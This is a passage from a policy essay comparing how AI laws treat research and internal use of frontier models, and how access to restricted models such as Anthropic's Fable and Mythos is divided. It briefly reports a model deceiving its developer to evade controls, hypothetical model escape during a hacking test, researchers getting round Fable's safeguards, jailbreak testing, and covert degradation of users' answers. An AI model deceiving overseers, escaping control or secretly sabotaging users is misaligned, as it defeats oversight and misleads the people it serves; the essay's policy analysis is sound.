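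The duty is still fairly light. The company writes its own framework and sets its own risk thresholds, and the law doesn't define "extensively". "Catastrophic" also covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments to the bill removed internal-use assessments from public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The public can therefore read how a company plans to manage the risk, but not what it found. State officials still learn about internal use of models that the company never releases, which is much less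 certain under the EU's Code of Practice.

The revenue threshold spares small companies paperwork, but it also creates an exemption for some well-funded ones that legislators may not have intended. Suppose a start-up raises several billion dollars to train a frontier model, then uses that model only to automate research on a better one. Because the start-up sells nothing, it has almost no revenue and stays in the lower tier, where most duties begin with deployment or a serious incident.

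SB 53 is weaker on Case D. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported any injuries from the Hugging Face breach. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, but not during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

That clause is the closest thing in SB 53 to an exemption for safety research. It is sensible, because a team that is trying to make a model deceive its researchers shouldn't have to file a report each time the model does. The clause probably wouldn't help a company whose model deceived staff during a hacking test, because that test was meant to measure hacking.

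California's compute threshold of 10^26 operations also leaves out many models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26, where the EU's heaviest duties on models apply but California's law doesn't. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so the true number above the threshold was probably higher.

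### Exempting an institution or a purpose

New York rewrote its RAISE Act to match California's law closely. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same compute and revenue thresholds, and *Section 1421 Transparency requirements* (2026) repeats the duty to manage catastrophic risk from internal use almost word for word.

New York also requires large developers to register. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. "Develop" covers training and "operate" presumably covers internal use, so a company can't avoid registering by keeping its model in-house. The statement contains only the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day plus any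 fees owed, which is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. But the regulator can at least use the register to see which companies to ask about internal models, which Kwon and Casper identified as a gap in other laws.

The bigger difference from California is in the exemptions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026) lists two. One covers accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they are engaging in "academic research regarding artificial intelligence models". The other covers the Empire AI consortium (a group of New York research institutions that share a computing centre) and a related institute. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1426* (2026), checked on 8 August, has the same wording.

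The exemption for Empire AI depends only on the institution, so nothing in the law applies to the consortium, whatever it does with a model. The EU's scientific-use exemption depends on purpose and would in principle treat a university and a company alike. New York's university exemption requires both a qualifying institution and qualifying work.

Some hypothetical examples show how much this matters. Each involves a frontier model running in New York and an organisation with enough revenue to be a large developer:

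- Columbia University trains the model to study how models deceive people. It is exempt.
- An AI company's researchers do the same study. They are not exempt, however academic their work is.
- Princeton does the study using a data centre in New York. On the plain wording it isn't exempt, because it is in New Jersey.
- Columbia then sells a hospital access to the model. It is exempt for the study but not for the sales.
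- Empire AI does any of these things. It is exempt.

An exemption based on institution is easy to apply because a regulator only has to check a name, and it is hard to abuse because a company can't easily become an accredited university. But a badly contained model is just as dangerous whichever institution runs it. An exemption based on purpose treats institutions alike, but someone has to find out what the purpose really is. New York requires both, which limits the damage if either test fails but excludes safety researchers at companies and non-profits, who do much of the work on frontier models.

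The phrase "regarding artificial intelligence models" narrows the exemption further. A university that trained a frontier model to study proteins would be doing research *with* AI, which a strict reader could say isn't research *regarding* AI models. The EU's scientific-use exemption is clearest for that kind of work and more doubtful for research on AI itself.

The exemption still matters little in practice, but the final law made it more important by counting all revenue, whereas the 2025 text counted only spending on computing for frontier models. A large private university can bring in more than $500 million from tuition, grants and hospitals without selling any AI. If it ever trained a frontier model, it would need the exemption to avoid the duties the law places on companies.

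The exemption could also let a company avoid any duties by obtaining a frontier model that someone else had trained. Under an early version of the bill, published by the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the new owner became the "large developer" and took on the duties. The final definitions don't include that rule. A developer is somebody who trained a model or started to, so a company that bought a finished model from a university could argue that it had done neither. The argument would be weaker if the company trained the model further, since later training counts towards the compute threshold.

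Governments get a broader exemption than universities. Both states exclude the "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. New York's list of who can be a developer also ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that public bodies aren't on it. A federal laboratory could therefore run the test in Case D with fewer duties than a company running the same test.

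### Laws that depend on access

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers activities throughout an AI system's life that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities "have the potential to interfere with" those three things.

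This exception to the exemption is broader than the one in the EU AI Act, under which testing loses its protection if it takes place in real-world conditions. Under the convention, protection depends on what the test could do to people. A hacking test with a live internet connection has the potential to expose private data, and a government could say so before anything went wrong. The Commission official who spoke to Euronews would have waited until the model escaped and affected the EU market.

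The convention is less clear about Case C, where a company's engineers use a model every day but no customer has it. The company could say that the model is "not yet made available", but the phrase doesn't specify to whom. On an ordinary reading, a tool that a thousand employees rely on is available for use, so the exemption should no longer apply.

All of this matters less than it would in a statute, because the convention binds governments, not companies. Each government that joins has to address risks from private companies, but can choose whether to apply the convention's rules to those companies or use other measures. The convention also exempts national defence and lets governments exclude activities that protect national security.

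China draws a much simpler line. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer services to the public in mainland China. Article 2 expressly excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering such a service. The exclusion doesn't depend on purpose or capability, so it covers a bank's internal chatbot as well as the country's most capable model if only its developer uses it. Case C is also outside the measures, although other Chinese laws on data and cybersecurity may still apply.

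This makes sense because many of the measures' duties concern what the public sees, such as banned political content and labels on AI-generated material. A government mainly worried about what a chatbot tells millions of people has little reason to regulate one that only engineers use. The same line would be a poor choice for a law about models escaping or helping to build their successors. Some duties also affect the research stage, because a provider must use lawfully obtained training data. As in the EU, a laboratory that keeps no records may have trouble when it launches a product.

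South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has no general exemption for research, though it exempts AI developed and used only for national defence or security. Its duties fall on AI businesses, and it defines an AI developer as someone who both develops and provides AI. A university group that keeps its model to itself therefore seems to be outside the Act, as does a company that has never supplied AI to anyone.

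The result may be different for a company that already sells AI, because it is an AI business under the Act. The duty to manage safety risks applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set. The company's unreleased model might therefore be covered if the company sells another one. EU law may produce a similar result in Case D, where a developer's duties can depend on whether it has a different product on the market.

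### Federal policy in the United States

Unlike the state laws, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 covers models based on how well they can hack. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials develop classified tests for "advanced cyber capabilities", and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to be a "covered frontier model". Coverage does not depend on training compute or the developer's revenue.

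This trigger is based more purely on capability than any other regime's here, but it creates no compulsory duty. The order told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order also rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

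A voluntary scheme doesn't need a research exemption, since researchers can stay out of it. Its timing also excludes most internal use. The 30 days come before a planned release to trusted partners, so the company in Case C may never reach the start of the review. Even if it does, its staff may already have been using the model for months.

Another part of the order is based on use and applies to everybody. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally. It has no research exception, but the crimes already existed, and prosecutors would still have to prove intent where the law requires it. That makes it more relevant to a criminal using an AI agent than to a developer whose test went wrong.

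Officials presented the finished framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August, but the administration doesn't plan to publish it. The available details come from press reports and unnamed sources. According to Nolan, the framework reportedly covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

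Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. This exclusion depends on how a developer releases a model, not why, so it isn't a research exemption. It would still leave out most models that academics publish. It would also leave out strong open models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which Nolan describes as the ones Washington worries about most, though those companies would be unlikely to volunteer anyway. Some American developers of open models fear that being left out will hurt them, because customers may prefer closed models that look government-approved.

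The framework may restrict internal use during the review. Nolan cites a report by the news site Axios that companies would hold submitted models in high-security environments, log all access in detail and limit their own employees' access. In Case C this would interrupt the work, but for at most 30 days, and companies were reportedly told to submit models when they were nearly ready to launch. A company could do a great deal of automated AI research before then. It would also have a reason to submit the model as late as possible, because the restrictions would slow down its own engineers.

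Critics disagree about whether the framework is too weak or too strong. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable rules, objects that only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calls it a "de facto licensing regime". Both complaints could be right, because secret criteria make it hard for the public to tell whether a review was strict and for a developer to tell whether it can really refuse one.

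### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace much of this with binding rules. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). As of early September, it was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

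The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts with the familiar threshold of 10^26 operations and then sorts developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A new official in the Commerce Department could raise these thresholds but not lower them.

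The spending test is a better measure of who is doing frontier research than California's revenue test. But the heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both tests, so a start-up with billions in investment and no sales would still avoid them. Dropping the revenue test would fix this, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

The bill's rules on internal use go further than California's. A large developer's framework would have to cover how it decides whether to use a model internally, even if that use would not be extensive. The developer would also have to report on catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, hire an outside auditor every year, and register before it could "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model. A very large developer would also need a licensed independent organisation to keep checking whether its safeguards were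 adequate for both internal and released models.

The bill would also probably have covered the Hugging Face breach. It copies California's list of critical safety incidents but removes the condition that a loss of control must cause death or injury. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it had good reason to believe one had happened. The bill doesn't define "control", so OpenAI could still dispute whether it had lost control of its models, but agents breaking into another company's servers without permission seems a clear enough example.

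The bill's strongest power applies directly to research. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's "development, deployment, or internal use" if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The maximum penalty would be $10 million per violation per day.

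No other regime discussed here gives a regulator such clear power to stop an experiment. In Case D, the Secretary could halt a dangerous test before the model got out, if someone had told the government about it in time.

The summary lists no exemption for research or universities. It says the bill would override state laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS reports makes outside evaluations compulsory. New York's universities would then lose their exemption. This would matter little in practice, because a university would have to spend $1 billion on AI in three years before the heavier duties applied. States could still set many of the rules on how people and businesses use AI, while the federal government would set the rules for frontier developers.

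### The regimes compared

| Regime | What triggers the duties | Who or what is exempt | Is internal use covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Supply or use in the EU; heavier duties for listed uses and for models above 10^25 operations | AI made only for science; work before release | Disputed |
| California, SB 53 | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No research exemption | Yes, for large developers |
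| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | Universities in the state, for academic research on AI; Empire AI | Yes, for large developers |
| Council of Europe convention | Possible interference with human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could cause such interference; defence | Unclear |
| China, 2023 measures | Offering generative AI services to the public | Anyone who doesn't offer such a service | No |
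| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Providing AI; safety duties above 10^26 operations | Defence and national security | Possibly, if the company also provides AI |
| US executive order and August framework | Hacking ability in classified tests; voluntary | Reportedly, open-weight models | Only during the review, reportedly |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill) | Training above 10^26 operations; heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | No research exemption listed | Yes, for large developers; emergency orders can reach any frontier developer |

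## Who gets access to powerful models when research is exempt?

The companies that train powerful models get access first, and then they and, increasingly, the US government decide who else gets it. A research exemption frees people from legal duties but doesn't give them a model to do research with. A university and an AI company may benefit from the same exemption, but only the company has the weights of its best model. People disagree about whether safety law widens this access gap between the models a developer's staff can use and those outsiders can use.

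### Two explanations for one gap

One explanation blames the exemption:

- A law puts duties on releasing a model but few or none on using it for research in-house.
- Releasing the model therefore costs more, in tests, paperwork and delay, than keeping it inside the company.
- The company holds its strongest models back for longer, or never releases them.
- Its staff use those models for research, including research on the next model.
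- The next model is better as a result, and the staff get that one first too.

The cycle can repeat with each new model, so a small lead could grow without anyone intending to shut others out.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that a company would hold a model back to avoid release rules. A company that sells access loses money every week it waits, and a rival may launch first. Publishing a transparency report, as California requires, probably costs far less than that. The law would change few release decisions unless its requirements were much heavier or the model were much more useful in-house than on sale. A model might be that useful in-house to a company close to automating its own research.

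In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, criticizes safety rules that apply to the models themselves. He was responding to the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act and to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing and deploying frontier models.

Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people won't use it to do harm. If the law requires a guarantee, a company can comply only by keeping the model to itself and selling a narrow service, such as a chat window. Its staff can still train the full model further on their own data, study its internal workings and use it to build better models, so they pull ahead of everyone who has only the chat window. A licensing system would make this worse by requiring newcomers to get permission before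 they could catch up.

Howard also doubts that the restrictions would stop the most dangerous people. Weights are easy to copy, so criminals could steal them or bribe an employee, and a rich organisation could train its own model for about $100 million. The best models would then belong to the richest or least scrupulous. The $100 million figure is out of date, and the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years suggests that far fewer organisations could now afford to compete, which strengthens the worry about concentration.

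The two explanations lead to opposite remedies. Suppose a legislature requires a licence to release a frontier model but exempts research. Somebody who blames the exemption would extend the licence to in-house use, so that the developer's staff also had to wait. Howard would object that newcomers would then need a licence before they could start. He would drop the licence and punish harmful uses instead, which would give the public access too, including people who want to misuse the model.

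Both could still be right about the original law. It restricts the version that outsiders get but not the insiders' version, so the release rule and the exemption each contribute to the gap.

### Five ways outsiders fall behind

*Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from the summer of 2026, separates five causes of an access gap. It is mainly about safety researchers, auditors and others who want to make the future go well, and it leaves out the general public, rival companies and governments. It ranks the causes roughly like this, with the most serious first:

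- **Non-release.** The company never offers its best model to outsiders, or offers it only to partners such as the military.
- **Delay.** The company does release the model, but its staff have it months earlier.
- **Safeguards.** Outsiders get the model with refusals and filters that don't apply to staff.
- **Cost and usage limits.** Outsiders can't afford to run the model as much as staff do, or the company caps their use.
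- **Customisation.** Staff can train the model further for their own tasks, and outsiders can't.

A research exemption matters most when a company withholds or delays a model, because it lowers the company's costs before release. A release rule can also contribute to the safeguards gap if the company adds filters to comply with it.

The post expressed optimism about safeguards, partly because its author hadn't seen outside safety researchers complain about them. Several people then complained in the comments. One wrote that filters on hacking had been "a huge issue" for their work on AI control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do. A commenter from METR wrote that permanently working under the safeguards on Anthropic's new public model would badly affect METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research. Another researcher had run about two million tokens (small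 chunks of text) of work on small models through the same filters that day without trouble. These accounts are anecdotes, but they come from the safety researchers the post is about.

Another commenter distinguished studying a model from using it to get work done. METR has said that, for a pre-release evaluation, OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards. This access would help METR judge whether the model was dangerous, but wouldn't necessarily let its staff use the model to speed up their other research. An auditor may need the weights, or permission to retrain the model, far more than a fast assistant, while a group designing new safety methods may need the assistant far more.

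Cost is also only a minor concern in the post, which predicts that philanthropists will be able to cover rising prices if companies sell to outsiders without a markup. So far, prices for this class of model have fallen. According to Anthropic, Fable 5, the public model the commenters were discussing, launched in June 2026 at less than half the price of the company's earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further cut in November, from $10 to $8 per million input tokens. But a lower price per token doesn't help much if the best way to use a model is to run thousands of copies of it for a week.

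### What a three-month delay could cost

The post argues that a fixed delay matters more as AI progress speeds up. It measures this using "uplift", which is how many times faster software research goes with AI than without it. If insiders have the best model at time *T* and outsiders have the best model from a period *d* earlier, the gap between them is:

uplift(*T*) ÷ uplift(*T* − *d*)

If uplift doubled every three months, outsiders who were three months behind would always work at half the insiders' speed. The gap would widen only if the doubling time got shorter. The post illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how AI might automate AI research. The ratios below follow from those figures.

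| Date | Insiders' uplift | Outsiders, 3 months behind | Insiders' advantage | Outsiders, 6 months behind | Insiders' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8x | 2x | 1.4 times | 1.5x | 1.9 times |
| February 2029 | 84x | 9x | 9 times | 3.3x | 25 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700x | 84x | 20 times | 9x | 189 times |

Each figure for outsiders is an earlier figure for insiders. In May 2029, outsiders with a three-month delay have the model that insiders had in February, which gives them an uplift of 84x. In June 2028, a day of insiders' work would take outsiders a day and a half. Less than a year later, with the same three-month delay, it would take them nearly three weeks.

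These are illustrations, and the post puts question marks beside the outsiders' figures for June 2028. They also depend on several assumptions:

- AI greatly speeds up the research that produces better AI. If experiments are limited by the supply of chips, an uplift of 1,700x may never happen.
- The delay stays the same. METR's estimate of two months for the current internal lead is shorter, but the post expects delays to grow as models need more vetting. Government reviews like those in the August framework could add to them.
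- Outsiders do the same kind of work as insiders. The post admits that its table probably overstates the gap, because outsiders tend to work on problems where AI helps less than it does with software.
- Outsiders can run as many copies of the model as insiders can.

The exact dates matter less than the first assumption, that progress will accelerate. A three-month delay is a lasting nuisance if progress doesn't accelerate, but if it does, outsiders could become unable to follow what insiders are doing.

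Even then, the harm depends on what outsiders want to do. In the forecast for May 2029, a biologist with an uplift of 84x would work 30 times as fast as an insider did the previous June, and might have little reason to care that someone else was faster still. The gap would matter a great deal to an auditor checking a company's research, because the company would produce new systems about 20 times as fast as the auditor could study them.

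### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Anthropic restricted what outsiders could do with its best public model, even though no AI safety law required it to. On 9 June it launched one model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of approved organisations.

According to the launch post, filters would pass a Fable user's request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, if it involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation, which means training a rival model to copy Claude's abilities. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever the filters did this.

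*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes a fourth restriction from the model's system card, a 319-page safety document. If a user asked for help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips, Fable would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or lightly retraining the model, and these safeguards would "not be visible to the user".

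Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The backlash still began within hours. Ready, who trains small models for a travel app, pointed out that a developer who got a bad answer could no longer tell whether the model was confused, the problem was impossible or a hidden policy had taken effect. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis and others called the limits "secret sabotage". Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based regulation, said they strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour.

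Anthropic apologised the next day, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but made it visible. Fable would now openly pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and developers who connected their own software to the model would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic gave several reasons for having a restriction at all. In the system card, it noted that its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and argued that the safeguard would avoid helping those most willing to break the ban. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that Anthropic also cited national security, for example not wanting foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips.

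The national-security reason is about safety in a broad sense, but the ban on competing models protects Anthropic's business whether or not the competitor is dangerous. Secrecy may have been useful, because a determined user who sees an open refusal can try different wording. But the 0.03% would have included some honest developers who then relied on worse code.

Howard responded that the restriction applied to the wrong people, because Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while making it harder for others to do the same. Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model promise not to use it for frontier AI work but let everyone else use it, and wrote that the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition".

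That doesn't follow, because a company in second place could use the top model to build something better, which would move the frontier. The new leader would have to stop, but the old leader could start again, so the two could keep overtaking each other. The proposal would also need someone to rank unreleased models, and a company could avoid the restriction by staying a close second. Still, the proposal would probably narrow the access gap. It is also close to the reverse of a research exemption, since it restricts the leader's research and encourages release. Howard's 2023 essay had argued against regulating development, although this proposal was for a company promise, not a law.

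Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, cared more about the deception, writing in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* that the silent manipulation cost Anthropic more trust than an open restriction would have. Lambert expected AI companies to restrict research on frontier AI eventually, but thought they were wrong to see themselves as the future managers of scientific progress. In Lambert's view, science depends on independent people checking each other's ideas, which one company can't do alone. Lambert wanted Anthropic to verify the identities of academics and non-profit researchers and give them a version without the safeguards.

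Lambert's proposal is easier to carry out than Howard's, and Anthropic already does something similar for other fields. But the proposal wouldn't satisfy Ready, whose travel app is neither academic nor non-profit.

A research exemption could not have prevented any of this, because the restrictions were company policy. The EU's scientific-use exemption applies only to obligations under the AI Act and doesn't change Anthropic's terms of service. Howard predicted in a 2023 essay that rules on models would leave outsiders with a limited service, but in this case the company itself chose to limit the service, partly for commercial reasons.

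### How the safeguards affected biologists

The biology filters affected many more scientists than the restrictions on AI research did. At launch, Fable passed most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Meanwhile, Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that nine of the 14 proteins they targeted had yielded strong drug candidates.

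Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the filters were so broad. Useful and dangerous requests in biology can look almost identical. Scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic chose to launch with nearly all biology requests blocked, because improving the filters to tell such requests apart would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

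In August, Anthropic retrained the filter and reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People could now ask Fable to explain their lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions. The filter still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't "yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

The company's filter affects the biologist in Case B more than the law does. EU law imposes almost no duties in that case, but protein design is a kind of molecular design, so Fable would pass the request to a weaker model.

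Scientists have had more help with the cost of models than with access to them. Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions in late August, but these don't remove the limits on biology and chemistry. According to an Anthropic support page, the company's programme of free credits for scientists doesn't include non-public models.

Anthropic also has its own interests in biology. Its *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes partnerships with six organisations that develop medicines, along with its own drug discovery programmes, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. The company has opened a biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*, reports the company's statement that it isn't "competing with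 pharma and biotech companies", and suggests that it may plan to license its discoveries to them.

Anthropic helps decide which biologists can use its best model while its own scientists use that model to look for drugs. None of this is evidence of favouritism, but a drug company that applied for access and didn't get it would have reason to wonder why, and it couldn't easily find out.

### Who gets Mythos

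Anthropic first restricted a model of this class in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to a limited group under Project Glasswing, mostly organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts their number at about 150. Members could upgrade to Mythos 5 in June.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on 12 June, three days after that launch, the US government applied export controls to both models. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards and made the model identify software flaws. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off everyone. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of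 US organisations on 26 June, and the public got Fable back on 1 July.

Unlike the limits on AI research, this restriction on access was a legal one. Access still favoured American organisations after the government lifted it. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September launch post for the next version, says that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The company was working with the government to admit more partners, including foreign ones.

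Organisations can now apply for Mythos through two trusted-access schemes:

- The Cyber Verification Program is for defensive security work. In September it covered only some of Anthropic's weaker models, but by November it included Mythos.
- The Life Sciences Verification Program is for professional research in biology and medicine. It loosens the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place. Anthropic chose the first participants in partnership with the US government.

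OpenAI similarly gives unrestricted access to its models with strong hacking abilities only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

AI safety researchers are the most obvious group without an access scheme. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* knew of programmes that loosen safeguards on hacking, but none that loosen safeguards on AI research. Another reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, didn't have a version of Fable without the AI research safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice expects companies to give evaluators versions with minimal safeguards, but only for testing the model's risks. Safe harbours protect outside researchers from legal action, but that doesn't help researchers who can't get the model.

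A safety group also can't easily earn a place by improving its security. The post revises an earlier expectation that security would be the main obstacle, since Anthropic chose the Glasswing members because they looked after important software. Nationality then became an obstacle too. A small European group studying deceptive models would have failed on both counts, however good its security.

Companies have good reasons to check applicants, and governments to care who gets a hacking tool. But companies' decisions about access have some of the effects of a public licence without the usual protections. A regulator normally publishes its criteria and lets rejected applicants appeal, while a company can generally choose its customers without offering either.

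### The case for unequal access

The main argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that it gives defenders time. According to Axios, Anthropic found that the model could write an exploit in 31 minutes for an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. It takes much longer for the software's maker to fix a flaw and for millions of people to install the fix. Giving the model first to the people who maintain the software lets them find and fix some flaws before attackers have it.

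A smaller group also offers fewer opportunities for misuse, and a company can investigate 150 organisations much more thoroughly than millions of customers. Filters don't remove the need to limit access, because someone may find a way round them. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5, people searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely.

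Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for the September models that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company thought the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, though it wasn't certain.

This argument justifies a temporary gap in access better than a permanent one, because defenders need a head start only while they are fixing their software. Anthropic has partly followed that logic. From September, about five months after the Glasswing partners got Mythos Preview, any Fable user could search source code for vulnerabilities, though Fable still wouldn't write exploits. Biology has no equivalent of a software update that protects everyone from a new pathogen, so the same reasoning could keep the biology limits in place for years.

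But the argument doesn't explain every restriction. Making Fable worse at helping rivals train models doesn't give anyone time to fix a software flaw. It might slow down a dangerous competitor, but it also slows down harmless ones and leaves Anthropic's own research unaffected. There is also no obvious reason why a company can vet virologists but not safety researchers.

Access restrictions can also fail. According to a headline on the trade site VKTR, an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to "Anthropic's Most Dangerous AI" days after its launch. If true, this supports the part of Howard's argument that some of the people most determined to get a restricted model may succeed, while people who follow the rules go without it.

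### How large is the gap now?

For most users, the gap between Fable, the public version of Anthropic's model, and Mythos, the restricted version, is small. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions in Anthropic's early data never triggered a fallback, and the company says Fable performed essentially as well as Mythos in those sessions. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) attributes the difference to anti-hacking filters that interrupted tasks unrelated to hacking.

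The restrictions affect some users more than others, which averages don't show. A programmer may lose a few points on a benchmark, while a toxicologist can't use the model for most of a working day. Biologists might be missing much better protein designs. Anthropic reports that nearly 50% of Mythos 5.1's designs attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15%. The loss may be smaller than these figures suggest, because they don't compare Mythos with the weaker model that biologists can use.

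The evidence that restrictions prevent harm is harder to judge. Anthropic says, plausibly, that Glasswing partners have secured critically important software, but we can't tell how much the restriction contributed without knowing what attackers would have done if everyone had received the model in April. The Amazon episode suggests that some restrictions achieve little. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. The company used this to show that the bypass was minor, but it also means that Fable's filters had been blocking help that people could get elsewhere.

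The worst predictions about non-release haven't come true so far. *Model access for third-parties* gave roughly a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation that almost anyone could buy. Anthropic has since put two newer versions of Fable on general sale, but these are filtered, and its staff also have models that aren't on sale in any form.

Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes an internal research model that made more than 30 open-source biology programs run about four times as fast on average. Anthropic published the improved code, so outside biologists benefited from a model they couldn't use, although they didn't get to choose what it worked on.

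Neither this nor the tenfold speed-up in drug design shows that insiders' advantage compounds. Designing drugs faster doesn't produce a better AI model. The argument about exemptions depends on staff using their best model to build the next one, as in Case C, and on outsiders being unable to do the same.

There is also little sign so far that research exemptions caused the gap. The restrictions on Fable and Mythos came from Anthropic's own policies and an American export order. California's SB 53 has no general research exemption and has covered large developers' internal use since January 2026. It probably applies to Anthropic, yet the company kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. SB 53's duties are light, so a stricter law might have had more effect on what staff could do with the model, but it wouldn't have given anyone else access.

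## What is the case for regulating uses?

Supporters of use-based rules argue that the harm AI does depends on what people do with it, so the law should regulate the use of AI in areas such as hiring, lending or medicine, and not the models themselves. The argument is strong where the user is a known organisation under an existing regulator. It is weaker for criminals, who don't declare what they are doing, and for disasters so large that no one could compensate the victims.

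Regulating uses also reduces the need for a research exemption. If duties began only when somebody used AI for a regulated purpose, most research would not trigger them. Lawmakers need an exemption mainly when they regulate something broader, such as development or supply.

### The argument and its premises

The case has four main premises:

- Harm depends on the context in which people use a model.
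- Existing regulators already know their sectors.
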